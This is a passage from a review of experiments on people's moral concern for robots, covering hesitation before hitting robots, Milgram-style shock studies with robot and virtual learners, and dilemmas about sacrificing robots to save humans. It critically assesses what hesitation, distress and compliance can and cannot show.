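| Moving robot | 5.05 | 4.44 |

The difference for motionless robots was statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons, but the difference for moving robots was not. Darling and colleagues had expected movement to make people more reluctant, but it made no overall difference. They suggest that the toy's simple movements may have disappointed people who had just read about its adventures, or that some participants disliked insects.

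After the strike, participants answered questions about their own empathy. One scale measured empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. People who scored in the upper half hesitated for an average of 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for the lower half. Hesitation had no significant relation to scores on two other scales, which measured identifying with fictional characters and becoming distressed when others suffer.

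For motionless robots, empathic concern correlated with hesitation at .37 among people who had read a story and at –.12 among those who had not. Lalji (2015), in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, quotes Darling as saying that highly empathic people "responded hugely to the framing" and did not much care about the object when it was just an object. The correlations fit the direction of that claim, but "hugely" is too strong, since a correlation of .37 leaves most of the variation in hesitation unexplained. The difference between the two correlations is based on about 50 people and was barely significant (p < .044), and Darling and colleagues chose to examine motionless robots because the stories had made the greatest difference there.

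Even so, this is the best evidence from the hitting experiments that compassion can make people hesitate. Darling and colleagues argue that if people had hesitated only because the robot seemed valuable, the more compassionate ones would have had no reason to wait longer. In the motionless condition, more compassionate people did not hesitate longer when there was no story, as they should have if they were just more worried about breaking the lab's property. One participant wrote that they sympathized with Frank because they, too, had been at the lab for only a few months.

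The empathic concern scale measures general compassion, not stated concern about machines, so someone can score highly while believing that robots feel nothing. Participants also completed it after they had struck or refused to strike the robot, so those who had just noticed themselves hesitating may have described themselves as more compassionate.

### Asking people what they were thinking

Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, interviewed participants immediately afterward about their hesitation. The 65 interviewees all lived in Glasgow and were 18 to 83 years old, with 25 over 60. None had interacted before with Pepper, a 120 cm tall robot with large eyes and a childlike voice.

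Each participant spent about ten minutes with Pepper. They drew it and took notes on its appearance, then watched it do tai chi, pretend to vacuum and play an imaginary saxophone. For the last three minutes, Pepper helped them make a shopping list by asking simple questions, such as whether they preferred tea or coffee, while a hidden experimenter selected its replies. Pepper's lights flashed either in time with the participant's heartbeat or more slowly, because the researchers wanted to see whether synchrony would increase attachment, but it made no detectable difference.

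After a computer task in another part of the room, participants sat opposite Pepper again and put on safety goggles. The experimenter told them that this Pepper was one of ten shatterproof robots that would break safely and be easy to repair, and that the lab was studying what happens when someone has to hit a robot, for instance because it has malfunctioned. The experimenter handed them a metal mallet and asked for "one hard hit on the head." If participants objected, the experimenter said it was just part of the experiment, and a third protest counted as a refusal.

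Forty-four people stood up without protest, only eight protested more than once, and three refused. Riddoch (2021) counts the three refusals among 77 people in *Human—Robot Companionship*, the doctoral thesis that includes the study. Twelve of the 77 had no usable interview recording. Riddoch and Cross do not specify whether the 44 were among all 77 people or only the 65 with usable recordings, but they are a majority of either group.

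Most people hesitated for less than 25 seconds, and there were few protests. But in the interviews, 37 of the 65 participants said that they had not wanted to hit Pepper and had complied because they thought it was essential to the experiment. The table shows how many mentioned this and other thoughts or feelings. Most people mentioned several, so the numbers overlap.

| What participants mentioned | Number of 65 |
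|---|---|
| Not wanting to hit, but thinking it essential to the experiment | 37 |
| Pepper as a social presence, or as having gender, emotions or pain | 33 |
| Relief at not having to hit it | 31 |
| Needing time to process the task | 30 |
| Dislike of destroying property in general | 30 |
| Negative emotions such as guilt, stress or sadness | 29 |
| The cost of the robot | 25 |
| Conflict between knowing it was a machine and feeling bad | 24 |
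| Disbelief at the heavy mallet, or attention to it | 18 |
| A connection with Pepper | 16 |
| Worry about how Pepper might react | 13 |
| Planning how to do the most damage | 7 |

Many of these causes of delay are unrelated to concern for a robot. Participants had just finished a repetitive computer task, and 30 needed time to take in the experimenter's new request. Some had expected a plastic mallet and were surprised that it was metal. Twenty-five thought about how expensive Pepper must be, and three of them wondered whether they would have to pay for the damage. Six suspected a joke, four suspected a test of their morality, and three remembered Milgram's experiments. Some who worried about Pepper's reaction were afraid for themselves because they thought it might scream or hit back.

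Other answers suggest concern for Pepper. One person felt hitting it would be like hitting a puppy, and another felt it would be unfair because "I'm big you're small." Before giving the instruction, the experimenter had put Pepper on stand-by, which made it bow its head and stop responding. This may have made it seem less able to suffer, but one participant complained that Pepper "was just put to sleep" and had done nothing to deserve the blow.

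The figure of 33 includes people who thought Pepper might feel pain, but also people who spoke of it as having a gender, so we can't treat it as the number who believed Pepper could be wronged. The 24 who felt conflicted are perhaps more informative, because they described being upset even though they knew Pepper was only a machine. One of them wondered afterward why hitting it should be any different from smashing a computer.

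People who watch a robot being mistreated sometimes feel a similar conflict. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), viewers of robot abuse videos often called their sympathy for a six-legged, spiderlike robot surprising or illogical. They did not seem to feel the same need to justify sympathy for more animal-like or humanlike robots. Riddoch and Cross's participants did feel that need with a humanoid robot, possibly because they had been told to hit it and had to decide whether their feelings were a reason not to.

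The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. The experimenter who had just told people to hit the robot also asked them how they felt about it. People who had agreed to hit a friendly robot may have tried to make a better impression by exaggerating their reluctance, or they may have blamed the experiment because that was the easiest excuse. One researcher sorted most of the answers into categories. A second coded only six transcripts and fell ill before the two could discuss their differences. The exact counts therefore matter less than the variety of answers, which the coding is unlikely to have produced.

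### What hesitation time can and cannot measure

One person's delay is very weak evidence of moral concern. A participant who waits 20 seconds may feel sorry for Pepper, or may be examining the mallet or planning how to break a supposedly unbreakable robot. A short delay is also ambiguous. Four people told Riddoch and Cross that everything had happened so fast that they just followed the instruction, and one said they hadn't had time to think. Such a person might have refused if given a minute to reflect.

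Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more useful. If everyone receives the same heavy mallet, surprise at its weight should delay each group about equally, so a difference between the groups must come from whatever the researchers varied. But what they varied may affect more than concern. A robot that follows a flashlight looks more expensive as well as more intelligent. Horstmann and colleagues thought that Nao's plea caused the longest hesitation where it was most puzzling. Being told to hit Frank after reading a cheerful text about his favorite color is stranger than being told to hit an unknown toy, and people may need an extra second or two to make sense of it.

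Darling and colleagues' empathy measure is valuable here because confusion and cost should slow down compassionate and less compassionate people about equally. A link between compassion and delay is therefore a reason to think that feeling for the robot played some part. Riddoch and Cross could have made a similar check by comparing the hesitation times of people who did and did not mention a connection with Pepper, but they don't report this comparison. They did compare questionnaire answers between the ten people who described a bond or friendship and the other 55. The two groups did not differ significantly in empathy, negative attitudes toward robots or the tendency to anthropomorphize, but with only ten people in one group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

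Refusals create another difficulty, since a person who never strikes has no hesitation time. Darling and colleagues recorded each refusal as one second longer than the longest time anyone else had taken. This choice affected the averages but not the statistical tests, which used only the order of the times. The researchers don't report how many people refused.

Riddoch used the same rule for Pepper, so each of the three refusers received a time of 101 seconds. All three were among the 37 people who had seen lights slower than their heartbeat. This group averaged 18.5 seconds, compared with 14.8 for the group with synchronized lights, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the refusers, the slower-light group would have averaged about 11 seconds, so the order of the two groups depends on how one scores the three refusers. Riddoch advises against using reaction time alone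 to measure how much people like a robot.

More recent research on robot abuse often doesn't ask anyone to hit anything. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), about 200 participants reported their anger at the mistreatment of robots and answered open questions about whether robots deserve protection. This spares participants the stress that some felt in front of Pepper, including one who was "ready to cry." But it measures what people say about mistreatment, not whether the angriest of them would refuse to hit a robot with a mallet.

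### Why compliance does not show indifference

The Microbug students destroyed their robots, and nearly everyone in the Pepper experiment stood up to hit it, but they may still have had moral concern for the robots. In both experiments, the experimenter gave reasons that even a concerned person might accept. The experimenter said that Pepper would be easy to repair and that the research might make robots safer, and told the Microbug students that their robot would otherwise pass on its defects. A participant could think that hurting a robot for fun is wrong and still consider this particular blow justified, in which case there would be no gap between attitude and behavior.

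We also can't tell how many participants were reluctant for Pepper's sake. Of the 65 people interviewed, 37 complied against their wishes and 33 spoke of Pepper in social or emotional terms, so anywhere from five to 33 people could belong to both groups. Others may have been reluctant only because they dislike waste. One participant said that smashing a toaster would be just as pointless, given how hard its designers had worked on it.

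Standing up to hit the robot also differs from hitting it. Twenty people talked about giving Pepper only a light tap, although the experimenter had asked for a hard hit. That would have technically followed the instruction while sparing the robot most of the harm, but Riddoch and Cross's measure does not distinguish these people from the seven who planned to do as much damage as possible. Five people said they had been excited about smashing something supposedly shatterproof, and one participant was disappointed to lose the chance to "destroy something very expensive."

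Some of the people who complied probably were indifferent. Seven said they had thought nothing and felt no emotion, and Riddoch and Cross believed them. One explained, "it's your experiment, it's your robot, sure." But another participant, who "absolutely did not want to" hit Pepper, gave much the same reason for standing up, and added that they would have refused if the experimenter had owned Pepper privately and asked them at home.

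## Giving electric shocks to a robot on orders

Several studies have used Stanley Milgram's obedience procedure to see how far people will go in hurting a robot or a virtual character. At Yale University in the 1960s, Milgram told participants that he was studying how punishment affects learning. Each participant tested a "learner" on word pairs and had to give him an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but participants didn't know this. As the voltage rose, the learner protested and begged to be let out. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue.

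In one version of Milgram's experiment, 65% of 40 participants went on to 450 volts. Participants were more likely to refuse when the learner was closer, and 40% went to the end in the "Proximity" version, where the learner was in the same room. Almost all participants showed signs of distress, and many said they were worried about the learner.

### A robot as the learner

Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, repeated the Proximity version of Milgram's experiment with a robot as the learner. The Lego robot sat on a table in front of the participant, wired to a console for setting the voltage and giving the shocks. It could show emotions on its face and shake its arms, and its movements became more intense as the voltage rose. It spoke in a synthesized voice, with lines modeled on Milgram's script, including "My circuits cannot handle the voltage" and "I refuse to go on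 with the experiment."

The 20 participants were students or employees of Eindhoven University of Technology. The experimenter told them that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. They were to teach it 20 word combinations, shock it for each mistake, raising the shock by 15 volts each time, and carry on even if the robot refused. The experimenter stayed in the room, and if a participant wanted to stop, would urge them up to three times to continue before ending the session.

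All 20 participants gave the robot shocks of up to 450 volts. In Milgram's Proximity version, the average final shock was 315 volts. Bartneck and colleagues write that participants showed compassion for the robot, but that the experimenter's urging was always enough to make them continue. They don't report how many participants showed compassion, what they said or how often the experimenter had to urge them. A participant who tried to stop twice was much closer to refusing than one who never hesitated, but both count as having given 450 volts.

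The difference between 20 out of 20 and 16 out of 40 is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear. Bartneck and colleagues had no group with a human learner, so they compared students and staff at a Dutch technical university with Americans tested four decades earlier. Their instructions may also have made obedience easier. Participants knew that the robot might refuse and that they should shock it anyway, so its protests may have seemed like part of the test. Anyone who believed the story about the algorithm could also have seen the shocks as a training signal.

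Bartneck and Hu reported the experiment again in 2008 and acknowledged a possible ceiling effect. Every participant gave the maximum shock, so the experiment could not show whether any would have gone further. They concluded that either the media equation does not extend to abuse, or a robot is a social actor in a different sense from a person. To avoid such a ceiling in their follow-up, the Microbug experiment, they asked students to do something harsher, but the students still obeyed.

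### A virtual woman who wants to stop

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) used a computer-generated woman as the learner. All participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Participants sat beside an experimenter in a virtual-reality room with images projected on three walls and the floor. A participant who stayed to the end gave 20 shocks.

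Twenty-three participants saw and heard the woman throughout. She showed increasing discomfort, said she had "never agreed to this" and demanded to stop. At the second-to-last shock, her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. Another 11 participants saw her only briefly at the start. A partition then closed, and her answers appeared as text, without protests.

The experimenter put much less pressure on participants than Milgram's had. When they asked what to do, he said it was best for the experiment that they continue, but that they could stop whenever they wanted.

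| | Visible learner (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before giving all 20 shocks | 6 | 0 |
| Had wanted to stop at some point | 12 | 1 |
| Mean heart rate before the task (beats per minute) | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Mean heart rate early in the task | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Mean heart rate late in the task | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Median wait when the learner first fell silent near the end (seconds) | 23 | 7 |
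| Read the question again during that silence | 8 | 0 |

Six of the 23 people who could see the woman stopped early, although three of them gave 19 shocks and refused only the last one, after she seemed to have lost consciousness. The groups were so small that the difference in stopping could be due to chance (p is about .15 by Fisher's exact test). The evidence for a difference in wanting to stop is stronger (p = .0097). Slater and colleagues also excluded a participant who had quit after five shocks, and including this person would make it seven of 24.

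Everyone who had wanted to stop said it was because of negative feelings about what was happening. Five of the 12 in the visible group knew Milgram's work well and may have guessed that stopping was admirable, but this knowledge had no statistically significant effect.

Slater and colleagues also measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal that rises when people sweat. It was higher in the visible group, mainly during the later shocks, when the woman was protesting more. Heart rate rose in both groups at the start but kept rising only in the visible group. Both groups pressed the same button and heard the same buzz, so these differences probably came from the woman's behavior. We can't tell from this study whether seeing her, hearing her or receiving her protests mattered most, because the text-only group had none of these.

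The waiting times are easier to interpret than hesitation with a mallet. The written instructions said to count silence as a wrong answer, so participants did not need to wait long. Waiting or rereading the words gave the woman another chance to answer and avoid the shock. Some participants may have thought the program had crashed, but the text-only group faced the same silence and waited only about a third as long. Two participants in the visible group also admitted emphasizing the correct answers, which let them help her without disobeying the experimenter.

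The 26% who stopped is close to the 30% who left Nao on after its plea. In both experiments, participants had explicit permission not to do the harmful act. Bartneck and colleagues told their participants to ignore the robot's refusals, and none stopped. The victims and procedures also differed greatly, but the contrast matches the one between the iCat and Nao experiments.

### Watching someone torture a robot

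Other researchers have measured people's reactions without asking them to do any harm. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed participants one video of a person treating Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, kindly and another of a person torturing it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, there were 40 volunteers, and Pleo purred and babbled in the first video and made crying and choking noises in the second.

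The torture video produced more physiological arousal than the friendly one. Participants also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings after the torture video, and expressed empathic concern for the robot. Those who had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand did not respond detectably differently from those who had never seen it. Ten minutes may be too short for people to become attached to a toy.

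To compare reactions to robots and humans, the researchers then scanned the brains of 14 people as they watched videos of a person, a robot or an inanimate object being treated affectionately or violently. They found no difference in brain activity between the human and robot videos when the treatment was affectionate. They did find differences when it was violent, and W24's *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013) reports that these suggested more concern for the human. The participants' own reports of their feelings also suggested this. With only 14 participants, the study could easily have missed a difference in the affectionate condition, so it doesn't show that people respond equally to kind treatment of a robot and a human.

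In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 adults who saw pictures of human and robot hands in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger, or harmless ones. The later part of a brain wave called the P3 was larger for painful pictures, whether the hand was human or robotic. The earlier part was larger only for painful pictures of human hands, which Suzuki and colleagues took to mean that empathy for robots starts more weakly. But when they directly tested whether the effect of pain differed between human and robot hands, the result was only marginally significant, so the evidence for this interpretation is weak.

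### Distress, sympathy and refusal

These studies measure bodily distress, reported sympathy and refusal, which are easy to confuse. A racing heart or sweaty hands show that someone is aroused, but this may be because they pity the victim, dislike the screaming or feel awkward in front of the experimenter. Reported sympathy is more specific, though people also feel sorry for characters in films. Refusal requires a person to act on their reluctance.

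Sympathy, stated moral concern and refusal often don't occur together. In Slater and colleagues' visible group, six people wanted to stop but gave all 20 shocks. Bartneck and colleagues observed compassion but no refusals. The people who watched Pleo reported sympathy, but nobody asked them to torture it, so we don't know whether they would have refused. Sympathy also differs from stated concern, because someone can feel sorry for Pleo and still say, if asked, that it doesn't matter morally how people treat a toy.

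Distress at a victim's suffering may also be mostly about oneself. Psychologists distinguish empathic concern from personal distress, which is one's own discomfort at seeing someone suffer. *Virtual milgram* (2009) examined this by adapting Slater and colleagues' scenario for a brain scanner. Sixteen female students in Zurich gave a virtual woman shocks of 75, 150 or 225 volts whenever she answered incorrectly, knowing that neither she nor her pain was real.

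When the virtual woman showed pain, activity increased in the amygdala and other areas involved in processing emotion. It did not increase in the anterior cingulate cortex or the insula, which often respond both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. Participants who scored higher for personal distress on a questionnaire showed more activity in some of the areas studied, but scores for empathic concern did not predict changes in activity. The researchers concluded that participants had felt personal distress rather than concern for the woman.

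This is a tentative result from a small exploratory study. *Virtual milgram* relied partly on questionnaires about participants' general dispositions, which may not show how they felt in the scanner. In *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, Fabi, Weber and Leuthold (2019) showed people pictures of others in pain and found that the situation predicted both concern and distress, but general dispositions did not. In Darling and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, hesitation before hitting a toy robot was related to empathic concern but not to personal distress. That experiment measured a delay before acting, while *Virtual milgram* measured brain activity afterward.

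The missing activity in the cingulate and insula may be due to the victim being virtual. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, a brain-imaging study of people who gave or passed on orders, found activity in both areas when a real person received mildly painful shocks. Following orders may also play a part. Ellwood (2021), in *Brain imaging study reveals blunted empathic response to others’ pain*, describes a study in which people who hurt someone on orders had a reduced response in areas associated with perceiving others' pain.

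Fourteen of the 16 women in *Virtual milgram* gave every shock that the task required. The other two withheld some of the stronger ones. One of them withheld ten of the 12 stronger shocks in the first of three rounds and none after that. She may have been reluctant to cause more severe pain and then changed her mind, perhaps because a stern reminder appeared on the screen each time she failed to give a shock. She may instead have misunderstood the task at first, but then she would probably have missed some of the weak shocks too.

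### Why participants may have obeyed

Bartneck and colleagues inferred from their results that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans. Obedience alone is poor evidence for this. Many of Milgram's participants gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous shocks, but this doesn't show that they thought strangers have no moral standing. Any evidence from the robot experiment that people place a low value on robots must come from the fact that more people obeyed when the learner was a robot than when it was a person.

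But more people may have obeyed because they knew the robot could not feel pain. Someone can believe it is very wrong to torture anything that can suffer and still give a Lego robot 450 volts with a clear conscience. To find an attitude-behavior gap, researchers would need to know whether participants thought shocking the robot was wrong, and Bartneck and colleagues do not report asking them.

Slater and colleagues' interviews suggest that knowing nobody is hurt makes obedience easier. Some participants said they could continue only by reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. Yet six others with the same knowledge stopped. Slater and colleagues suggest that these people's explicit knowledge that the woman was artificial conflicted with an implicit sense that they were making her suffer. A simpler possibility is that they stopped because listening to her was unpleasant. The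 two explanations are hard to separate, because stopping ends both the woman's apparent suffering and the participant's discomfort.

Trust in the experimenter probably matters too. Milgram thought that people who obey an authority enter an "agentic state," in which they attend to the authority's demands and become insensitive to the victim. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) note in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* that this view has many critics, but that most rely on indirect or anecdotal evidence. The participants who emphasized the right answers for the virtual woman evidently still paid attention to her while they obeyed.

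Alternatively, participants may defer to the experimenter's expertise. If a scientist stays calm while the learner screams, everything is presumably going to plan. Deferring seems even more reasonable with a robot, since the experimenter should know what its circuits can withstand and whether anyone minds if it breaks. Like some of the people who stood up to hit Pepper, participants may have felt that this was the experimenter's decision.

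Researchers could test this by asking participants how much they identified with the experimenter and with the robot. For *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged Milgram's experiments with 14 professional actors and interviewed them afterward about how much they identified with the experimenter and the learner. If people who shock a robot identify strongly with the experimenter but also care about the robot, that would suggest they acted out of trust. If they feel no connection to the robot and don't care what the experimenter thinks, it is more likely that they place little value on the robot or believe it can't suffer.

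Researchers don't seem to have repeated the robot shock experiment in recent years, although better methods are now available. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) proposes a procedure in which volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks, with a separate order for each shock. Participants can obey some orders and refuse others, so the method can detect partial reluctance that a single maximum voltage wouldn't show. Participants couldn't trade roles with a robot victim, but researchers could still count each refusal.

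More recent studies have mostly examined how people feel about a robot's pain. *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (Chin, Haring and colleagues, 2026) measured the brain activity of 39 adults while they viewed and rated photographs of humans and robots, some showing a painful touch. The participants did not have to cause the pain or decide whether to stop it.

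Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research at Radboud University comes closer to the shock experiments. Heise online's *Study* reports that some participants had to shake a robot that either showed signs of pain, including pitiful noises, or showed none. Wieringa found that people feel guiltier about treating a robot badly if it appears to be in pain. Guilt is more informative than arousal because it concerns the person's own act, but we can't tell from it who would have refused to shake the robot if they had felt free to.

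## Sacrificing a robot to save people in moral dilemmas

In the mallet and shock experiments, participants had little reason to harm a robot except that a researcher wanted them to. In sacrificial dilemmas, people have a much stronger reason, because harming the robot saves human lives. These dilemmas are based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and you can pull a lever to divert it to another track, where it will kill one. Consequentialists would pull the lever because they judge acts by their outcomes. Deontologists hold that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome, and some of them would refuse to kill the bystander. Most people say they would pull the lever, but far fewer say they would push a large person into the trolley's path to stop it, even though both acts kill one person to save five.

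When a robot replaces the one potential victim in a moral dilemma, anyone who thinks of robots as appliances should find it easy to sacrifice the robot to save five people. If some participants refuse, they may have a concern for robots that they would not express if asked directly whether robots matter morally.

### A human, a humanlike robot or a machine

In *Saving the robot or the human?*, Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019) asked adults whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured people. If participants did nothing, the individual would be unharmed and the group would die. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was clearly a machine. Before deciding, participants read either a neutral story about the individual or one that gave it human qualities.

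Participants sacrificed robots more readily than humans, according to the summary in *Caring About Robots* (2019), but some refused to sacrifice a robot, and participants were more reluctant if it looked human. A humanizing story also made them more reluctant, whatever the victim looked like, according to Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023) in *Feeling with a robot*.

In a second experiment, some humanizing stories gave the robot agency and others gave it feelings. The stories about feelings did more to discourage participants from sacrificing it. This fits Ladak and colleagues' survey, in which perceived experience predicted moral concern for an entity much better than perceived agency did.

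As a group, participants were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, and attributing feelings to a robot reduced that willingness without removing it. Press coverage made the findings sound more dramatic, and a reader could easily conclude from it that participants valued robots above people. The press release from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), reported that many participants were ready to sacrifice the injured humans once they heard about the robot's supposed emotions. The Outline wrote that people became more willing to sacrifice strangers to save "their robot pals."

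An invented example shows how both versions could seem right. Suppose 95 of 100 people would sacrifice a robot after reading a neutral story, and 80 would after reading a story about its feelings. The story about its feelings would have made people less likely to sacrifice the robot, and 20 of them would let humans die to spare it, but a large majority would still save the humans.

### Why someone might spare the robot

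Radboud University presented the numbers more carefully in its press release, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019). The release reported Nijssen's view that people, under certain conditions, "endow robots with moral value." This is one plausible reading of the results.

Someone may refuse to sacrifice the robot without thinking it matters more than the injured people. They may dislike causing harm themselves, whoever the victim is, or distrust a scenario in which destroying a robot heals a group of strangers. These reasons could explain why some people always refuse, but they don't easily explain why more people refuse after a humanizing story, since a general dislike of causing harm should apply equally to a neutrally described robot.

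The humanizing stories may have worked simply because participants accepted the premise that the robot had experiences and emotions. A participant who accepted this was deciding the fate of a being that could suffer. They could consistently spare it and still think that no existing robot deserves any consideration, just as a reader can care about a talking rabbit in a novel without changing their mind about real rabbits.

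Descriptions can also change decisions about victims whose moral standing is not in doubt. *The Human Factor* found that participants in moral dilemmas sacrificed human victims less often when the researchers had made those victims seem more human. The participants presumably already believed that the victims mattered morally. A vivid description may have made harming the victims more distressing without changing how much participants thought they mattered, and a story about a robot could have the same effect.

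### Dogs, robots and the living

*Sacrificing the One for the Many* (2020), a conference presentation, describes an experiment at Boise State University. Online participants saw a picture of a human, a dog or a human-looking robot, along with a neutral or humanizing description and questions. They then decided in two dilemmas whether to sacrifice the pictured individual to save human lives. The researchers had expected the type of description to affect these decisions, but it made no significant difference overall.

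Participants were more likely to sacrifice robots than humans, but they sacrificed dogs about as rarely as humans. The division was therefore between living and non-living victims. The researchers had expected, or had at least designed the study to detect, a division between humans and the other two groups.

The abstract gives no sample size, so the lack of an effect from the description could mean that it has little influence or that the study was too small to detect one. The abstract also mentions a significant interaction, which probably means that the description mattered more for some victims than for others, but gives no details. The result for dogs is easier to understand because people already believe that dogs can feel pain. They need to be persuaded that a robot can, and a short description may not be enough.

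Schömbs and colleagues also found that a humanizing description had no significant effect, this time on participants' actual behavior. Their 180 participants worked online with a robot, either Pepper or the more technical-looking Panda, that gave them instructions in video clips. Half of the participants read about "Charlie," who was friendly and had enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends. The others read a technical description. Afterward, participants could sign a petition for the robot, write in its guestbook or simply leave. Neither the robot's appearance nor the description made a significant difference to their choice. Signing a guestbook is a trivial kindness, so this result doesn't contradict Nijssen and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that a friendly story will improve how people treat a robot.

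In another experiment that Schömbs and colleagues discuss, people donated more money to repair a robot after reading a technical description of it than after reading a humanizing one. The researchers suspected that the humanizing text had obscured what the robot was for and why it needed the money. When they made the practical value of the repair explicit in a second experiment, people donated slightly more after the humanizing description. Some donors may therefore have been paying to restore a useful machine.

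Children may give different weight to whether a victim is a human or a robot. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, preschoolers judged saving well-behaved robots about as appropriate as saving well-behaved humans. When both had behaved badly, the children judged saving the humans more appropriate. On this measure, protection seems to have depended more on good behavior for robots than for humans.

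### Robots that seem human in every way

If what matters is whether something is alive, then making robots more humanlike may not give them the same protection as people. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge imaginary robots that nobody could tell apart from humans. In one of six experiments, 201 people saw a picture of a woman described as a health store worker. Half read that she was human, and half read that she was a robot who could pass as human even in long conversations.

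On scales from 0 to 10, participants rated the human at 7.62 for being a living, biological organism and the robot at 0.95. They rated the human at 7.01 for qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul, and the robot at 1.72. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people deny robots humanlike qualities to favor their own kind. They call this anti-robot speciesism, by analogy with giving animals less moral weight because of their species.

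Prejudice is only one possible explanation. A robot that passes as human in conversation can behave like a conscious being, but someone can still doubt in good faith that it is conscious, perhaps because they think consciousness depends on biology. The participants' ratings show that they doubted it, but not whether they had a bad reason.

### Concern for robots sent into radioactive mines

De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment offers better evidence of a self-serving motive. They recruited 600 people and analyzed data from the 519 who passed a comprehension check. All participants read about robots "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally" and watched a video in which one of these robots, actually an AI-generated avatar, introduced itself.

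One group learned nothing more. A second group read that the robots' parts deteriorate over time until the robots die. The third read that people send the robots into places too hazardous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where radiation damages them and they die early.

Participants then rated their agreement with three statements about whether the robots could comprehend harm, such as that a robot would understand when it was being harmed. They also rated four statements measuring moral concern, including that it would be wrong to harm the robot intentionally, to let it die when this could be avoided, or to exploit it for personal gain.

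| What participants read about the robots | Capacity to comprehend harm (0–100) | Moral concern (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| They wear out and eventually die | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| They work in radioactive mines and die early | 40.1 | 35.3 |

Stated concern was about 16 points lower for the mining robots than for robots with no further description. Reading about robots that die of wear and tear had no detectable effect, so the mention of death alone can't explain the drop. The robots were supposed to have the same minds in all three groups, but participants judged the mining robots less able to understand harm.

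Stated concern fell when people were using the robots for dangerous work, but we can't say that usefulness alone caused this. People were also harming the mining robots, and the experiment had no group in which the robots did useful work safely or suffered radiation for no purpose. Comparing such groups would show whether people care less about a robot because they need it or because they have learned that others already treat it as expendable.

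De Freitas and colleagues explain the drop by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. They compare it to the "meat paradox", in which many people love animals but also eat them. People can reduce this discomfort by believing that the animals they eat have less of a mind. In a 2011 study by Boyka Bratanova and colleagues, people thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering when the researchers labeled them as food animals. De Freitas and colleagues adapted their questions from this study and from related work on meat by Brock Bastian and colleagues. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* had earlier noted that researchers had linked denying sentience to eating meat and using animals in laboratories, but had not yet tested the idea on AI.

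The resemblance to meat eating is close, but the motive is less clear. People who eat beef have something to justify, whereas De Freitas and colleagues' participants had not sent any robots into a mine and gained nothing from the mining, so it is unclear why they would feel uncomfortable. They may have identified with the humans in the story, or they may have had a good reason for their answers, such as the concern that people might have to enter the mine if robots did not. A participant with that concern may agree less strongly that it is wrong to let the robots die, without caring less about robots.

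That reason would not explain why participants also thought the robots understood harm less well. But in De Freitas and colleagues' statistical model, the difference in perceived understanding accounts for only about 4 of the 16 points of difference in concern, or 5 of the 14 points when the comparison is with robots that wear out. Participants also rated understanding and concern on the same page, so some may have decided first that the robots mattered less and then adjusted their view of the robots' minds to match. Or they may have inferred that robots which people routinely send to their deaths must be less humanlike than they had seemed.

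If people's concern for robots adapts to how they use them, a close match between what they say and what they do would be hard to interpret. It could mean that concerned people treat robots well, or that people who treat robots badly have stopped being concerned.

### Imagined trolleys and live mice

Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, finds Nijssen and colleagues' results alarming. He argues that the law places human life above all other values, and that sparing a robot instead of saving a person could be a crime. He raises the possibility of requiring manufacturers to mark robots so that drivers can recognize them in an emergency. But it is uncertain whether people who spare a robot in a dilemma would also do so in a real accident.

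Participants in Nijssen and colleagues' study made hypothetical choices. They could spare the robot without anyone being hurt, and might enjoy seeming kind or original. In a real emergency, they would have to watch people die for the sake of a machine and explain themselves afterward. De Freitas and colleagues' ratings are even further removed from behavior, because participants judged what is wrong rather than saying what they would do.

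In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared a hypothetical choice with what seemed to be a real one. Students at Ghent University first rated possible responses to ten trolley-style dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. The machine was not going to shock any of the mice, but the students didn't know this. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

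Of the students who imagined the mice, 34% said they would not press the button, while only 16% of those facing live mice let the timer run out. This difference (p = .017) is only suggestive. Both groups came from the same pool of students, but Bostyn and colleagues do not describe assigning them at random, and the hypothetical group had just answered ten other dilemmas. The result fits a 2012 study they cite, in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

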